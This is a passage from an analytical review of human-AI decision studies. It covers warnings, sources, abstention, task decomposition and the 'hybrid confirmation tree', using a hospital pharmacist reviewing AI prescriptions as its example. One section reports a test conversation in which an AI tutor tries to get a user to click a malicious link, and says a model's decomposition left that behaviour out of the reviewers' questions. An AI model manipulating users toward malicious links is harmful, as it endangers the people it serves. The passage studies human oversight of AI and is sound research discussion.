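This doesn't show what effect answering first had, because the researchers didn't compare people who answered first with people who saw the advice straight away. The re-arrest experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed included that comparison, and answering first improved how often people followed the AI but not their choice of when to follow it. So the procedure probably works mostly by raising people's threshold for following the AI. It also takes time, because a pharmacist who has to decide every case herself saves little work by using the AI.

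### Warnings

Vicente and Matute tested the simplest procedure, a warning of one or two sentences. Participants classified pictures of tissue as healthy or diseased according to which of two colors of cell was more common. An AI labelled each picture and always mislabelled those in which the colors were split 40 to 60. The participants then classified more pictures without the AI.

In the first experiment, 175 students were told that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, that 80% were correct, or nothing about its accuracy. In the second, 198 people read either a general warning that AI systems are fallible and can be biased, or no warning. The table shows how often participants misclassified pictures that the AI got wrong and equally difficult pictures that it got right. The last column shows how often they misclassified the first kind of picture once they no longer had the AI's recommendations.

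| Message | Errors where AI was wrong | Errors where AI was right | Later errors without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: none | 29% | 5% | 19% |
| Experiment 1: "80% correct" | 20% | 6% | 13% |
| Experiment 1: "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Experiment 2: none | 30% | 6% | 28% |
| Experiment 2: general warning | 17% | 6% | 14% |

People who saw the general warning followed fewer wrong recommendations and rejected no more of the right ones, so their *d′* rose from roughly 2.1 to 2.5. They also carried less of the AI's bias into their later work. The evidence that "20% wrong" works better than "80% correct" is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests, because the difference between those two groups wasn't significant.

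A hospital might not get the same result, because this task was easy. Anyone who looked carefully at a picture could see the answer, so a reminder to look was enough. A pharmacist has to open the patient's record to check a recommendation, and if she has no time for that, a warning may only make her reject more recommendations. Vicente and Matute cite experiments by Kim and Song in which people accepted fewer recommendations after learning the AI's accuracy, however the researchers phrased the accuracy information.

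In a third experiment, people who worked without the AI made fewer errors than people who had both the AI and the warning. When people already do a task well, a warning may limit the damage from bad advice, but withholding the advice works better.

Reviewers also can't tell from a general warning which recommendations to doubt. Training could help more if it taught pharmacists where a particular system makes mistakes, for example with patients on dialysis.

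### Advice that is easier to check

In Kim and colleagues' 2025 experiment, people relied less on incorrect answers when they saw sources or inconsistencies. These help people tell correct answers from incorrect ones only if people still accept the correct ones. Sources may allow this, because a pharmacist who opens a patient's blood test will find that it supports some recommendations and contradicts others. Inconsistencies are a less dependable clue, because a model can be consistently wrong.

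*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* tested another format, in which people saw the model's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. The participants were lay people, and the model, GPT-5-mini, had low confidence on all 122 questions. The suggestions raised people's accuracy from 43.5% to 60.9% on questions the model got right. On questions it got wrong, accuracy went from 19.3% to 24.6%, which was not a significant change.

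The researchers interpret this as overreliance, and when the model was wrong, 61% of participants' answers followed it. But participants who saw suggestions were no less accurate on those questions than participants who didn't. Many would have been wrong anyway, and replacing one wrong answer with another doesn't lower accuracy. The two gains also differ by only about 1.7 standard errors, so the suggestions may have helped about as much in both cases.

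Suggestions seemed most useful when they made an answer quicker to verify. On 24 questions, a correct suggestion changed the majority verdict from wrong to right, and 10 of these questions were about a long story that participants had in front of them. On 15 others, the suggestions misled a majority that had been right without them, and 8 of these were factual questions that people could have looked up online. With about three people per question, some of these reversals must be chance. Still, readers can use a suggestion to work out what to look for in a text, while on a search question they may rely on it instead of searching.

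### Giving people part of the problem

The same researchers also had GPT-5-mini split each question into smaller ones, pass those it was unsure of to a person, and combine all the answers into a final one. The paper's discussion describes participants as working without the model's answers, but according to its account of the interface, each smaller question came with the model's proposed answer. The experiment therefore doesn't test the effect of withholding advice.

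The procedure didn't significantly change accuracy, either when the model had originally been right (35.8%, compared with 43.5% for unassisted people) or when it had been wrong (20.5%, compared with 19.3%). Results varied widely between tasks. By majority verdict, the procedure raised the score on questions about long stories from 6 to 10 out of 16, but people contributed almost nothing to this gain because the model passed them only 0.5% of the smaller questions. On graduate-level science questions, the score fell from 6 to 1 out of 12.

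The worst result was on 17 conversations in which people had to judge whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously. Unassisted majorities were right about 9 of them, while the procedure gave the wrong answer on all 17. In one conversation, an AI tutor was trying to get someone to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini split the task of judging this conversation into ten questions about gardening topics, such as weeds and deterring cats, and none about the tutor's behavior. A reviewer can't catch a problem if the system being reviewed has left it out of the questions.

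### Letting the system abstain

An AI can also withhold advice when it is likely to be wrong. Reviewers then see fewer bad recommendations, but they may treat the remaining ones differently.

Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) studied the second effect in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, with 455 people who made eight personal finance decisions. One group's AI always gave advice. The other group read that their AI gave advice only when it judged that advice would help, and it displayed "No advice available" on two of the eight decisions. The researchers compared how often people in each group switched to the AI's choice on the last two decisions, when both groups received advice.

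Among the roughly 30% who rated their own financial skills highest, acceptance was 53.3% with the abstaining AI and 38.2% with the other AI. Among everyone else, it was 68.1% with the abstaining AI and 73.4% with the other. The abstaining AI's effect on acceptance differed significantly between the two groups, but the 5.3-point drop in the less confident group could be chance.

Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the rise to reduced mental effort, because the self-rated experts found the abstaining AI less tiring to deal with, but they estimate that this accounts for 2.3 of the roughly 15 percentage points by which acceptance rose. They found almost no direct effect of abstention, but their model assumed that any such effect was the same for experts and non-experts, so opposite effects in the two groups could have cancelled out.

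The experiment can't show whether abstention reduces overreliance, because the AI never gave unsound advice. It also abstained at random. The self-rated experts became more accurate with the abstaining AI, but all of its advice was sound, so accepting more of it was almost certain to help.

With a fallible AI, the result would depend on whether it abstains on the cases it would get wrong. Suppose a pharmacist accepts 30% of the 20 unsound recommendations in the hospital panel, which is 6. The AI then withholds 20 of its 100 recommendations, and because she now expects the rest to be better, she accepts 50% of the unsound ones that remain. If 12 of the withheld recommendations were unsound, 8 unsound ones remain and she accepts 4. If the AI withheld 20 at random, about 16 unsound ones remain and she accepts about 8, more than the original 6. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse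 Tasks* found that GPT-5-mini's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones on the tasks about suspicious behavior. Abstention based on that confidence would have been close to random on those tasks.

### Never showing the advice

All these procedures require someone to judge the AI's advice. The alternative is to have the person and the AI judge the case separately, then combine their answers using a fixed rule. The reviewer never reads the recommendation, so its wording can't influence her. She needs pharmacy skills, which she keeps practising, but doesn't need to be good at judging an AI.

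Berger and colleagues tested a rule called the *hybrid confirmation tree*. If the first person and the AI agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person decides the case, also without the AI's advice. With two possible answers, this amounts to a majority vote among two people and the AI, except that the second person votes only when needed. If each person is right with probability $p_H$, the AI is right with probability $p_{AI}$ and their errors are independent, the tree's accuracy is

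$$p_H\,p_{AI} + p_H^2(1 - p_{AI}) + p_H(1 - p_H)\,p_{AI}$$

The terms cover the cases where the first person and the AI are right, both people are right and the AI is wrong, or the second person and the AI are right and the first person is wrong. If each is right 80% of the time, the tree gives the right answer 89.6% of the time.

The researchers simulated the tree using answers that people in the ten datasets had given without AI. They tried every possible pair of these answers and compared the results with the answers of people who had seen the advice. The tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points and by 4.45 on average. It also did better than 11 of 16 versions of explained advice, about the same as 2 and worse than 3.

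When the AI was right, the tree was 10.4 points more accurate than people who saw the advice, but when the AI was wrong, the tree was 11.9 points less accurate. This serious drawback is not visible in the average. The table shows what happened when the AI disagreed with the first answer.

| | Person who sees the advice | Second person in the tree |
|---|---|---|
| Sides with the AI when it is right | 34% | 71% |
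| Sides with the AI when it is wrong | 20% | 53% |
| *d′* | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| *c* | 0.63 | −0.31 |

Berger and colleagues attribute the tree's advantage to people not telling good advice from bad well enough and taking too little advice. The last two rows suggest that the second reason explains nearly all of the advantage on average. The tree separates right from wrong AI answers about as poorly as people do, but it accepts far more of both. Its decisions are better overall, but it lets more of the AI's errors through, so it would be a poor choice for a hospital whose main aim is to catch those errors.

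More elaborate rules use both the person's and the AI's confidence. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* tested several such rules for choosing between the human and the AI answer to each question. The best was right on 69.3% of 952 questions, against 68.9% for the AI alone, a difference of about four questions. People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of questions, so a perfect rule would have gained 8.9 percentage points over the AI alone. The study had almost no chance of detecting an improvement as small as the one it found. The AI was also 19 points more accurate than the people, so the results provide little evidence about how such rules would perform when the two are closer in accuracy.

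### When a vote fails

The tree overrules the AI only if both people reject its answer. It therefore beats the AI alone only if two people who agree are more likely to be right than the AI is. With independent errors, this means

$$p_{AI} < \frac{p_H^2}{p_H^2 + (1 - p_H)^2}$$

The limit is an AI accuracy of 94% for people who are right 80% of the time, and barely above 50% for people who are barely better than chance. The tree did worse than explained advice only three times, all in a study of fake hotel reviews where people were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%. The formula predicts an accuracy of about 69% for the tree, so following the AI every time would have been better.

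In practice the problem is worse, because errors aren't independent. The cases an AI gets wrong are often hard for people too. When the AI was wrong and the first person was right, the second person was right only 47% of the time.

A vote also can't take account of evidence that only one party has. Suppose a pharmacist has just heard from the ward that a patient started dialysis this morning, which isn't in the record yet. The AI and a second pharmacist both work from the record and outvote her. Giving more weight to whoever has been right more often wouldn't help, because her advantage is specific to this case. Similarly, the two pharmacists can outvote the AI when it has found an old allergy note that they both missed. The hospital could let the parties exchange evidence after they have voted, though this brings back the risk that the most persuasive argument wins.

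### Costs, and the choice between two errors

Most of these procedures move the threshold, so choosing one requires deciding how harmful each kind of error is. In Berger and colleagues' data, replacing visible advice with the tree would prevent about 8 wrong rejections of the AI per 100 cases and add about 2.7 wrong acceptances. The tree is therefore the worse choice if a wrong acceptance does more than about three times as much harm as a wrong rejection. Showing the advice, compared with not using AI at all, prevents about 4.2 wrong rejections and adds 1.2 wrong acceptances, so it is worthwhile only if a wrong acceptance does less than about 3.5 times as much harm. If approving a bad prescription is four times as harmful as rejecting a good one, people would do better without AI than with either the visible advice or the tree. These figures are averages over very different tasks, so a hospital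 would need its own.

The tree also took more staff time. It needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, while the people who saw the advice worked alone. A fairer comparison would give both procedures the same amount of labor. People did 5.6 to 17 points better in the tree than with advice when the second person was a high performer, but 1 to 3.3 points worse when the second person was a low performer. So a hospital would do well to reserve its senior pharmacists for the disagreements.

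Reviewers may also abandon a procedure they find tiresome. Wolczynski and colleagues describe a field study by Lebovitz and colleagues in which radiologists in two of three departments stopped using the AI's advice because they found it too demanding to weigh. In Wolczynski and colleagues' own experiment, self-rated experts whose AI always gave advice accepted less of it over time, although all of it was good. Making pharmacists write down an answer before every recommendation would add to that work, so it may be better to require it only for drugs where a wrong dose is most dangerous.
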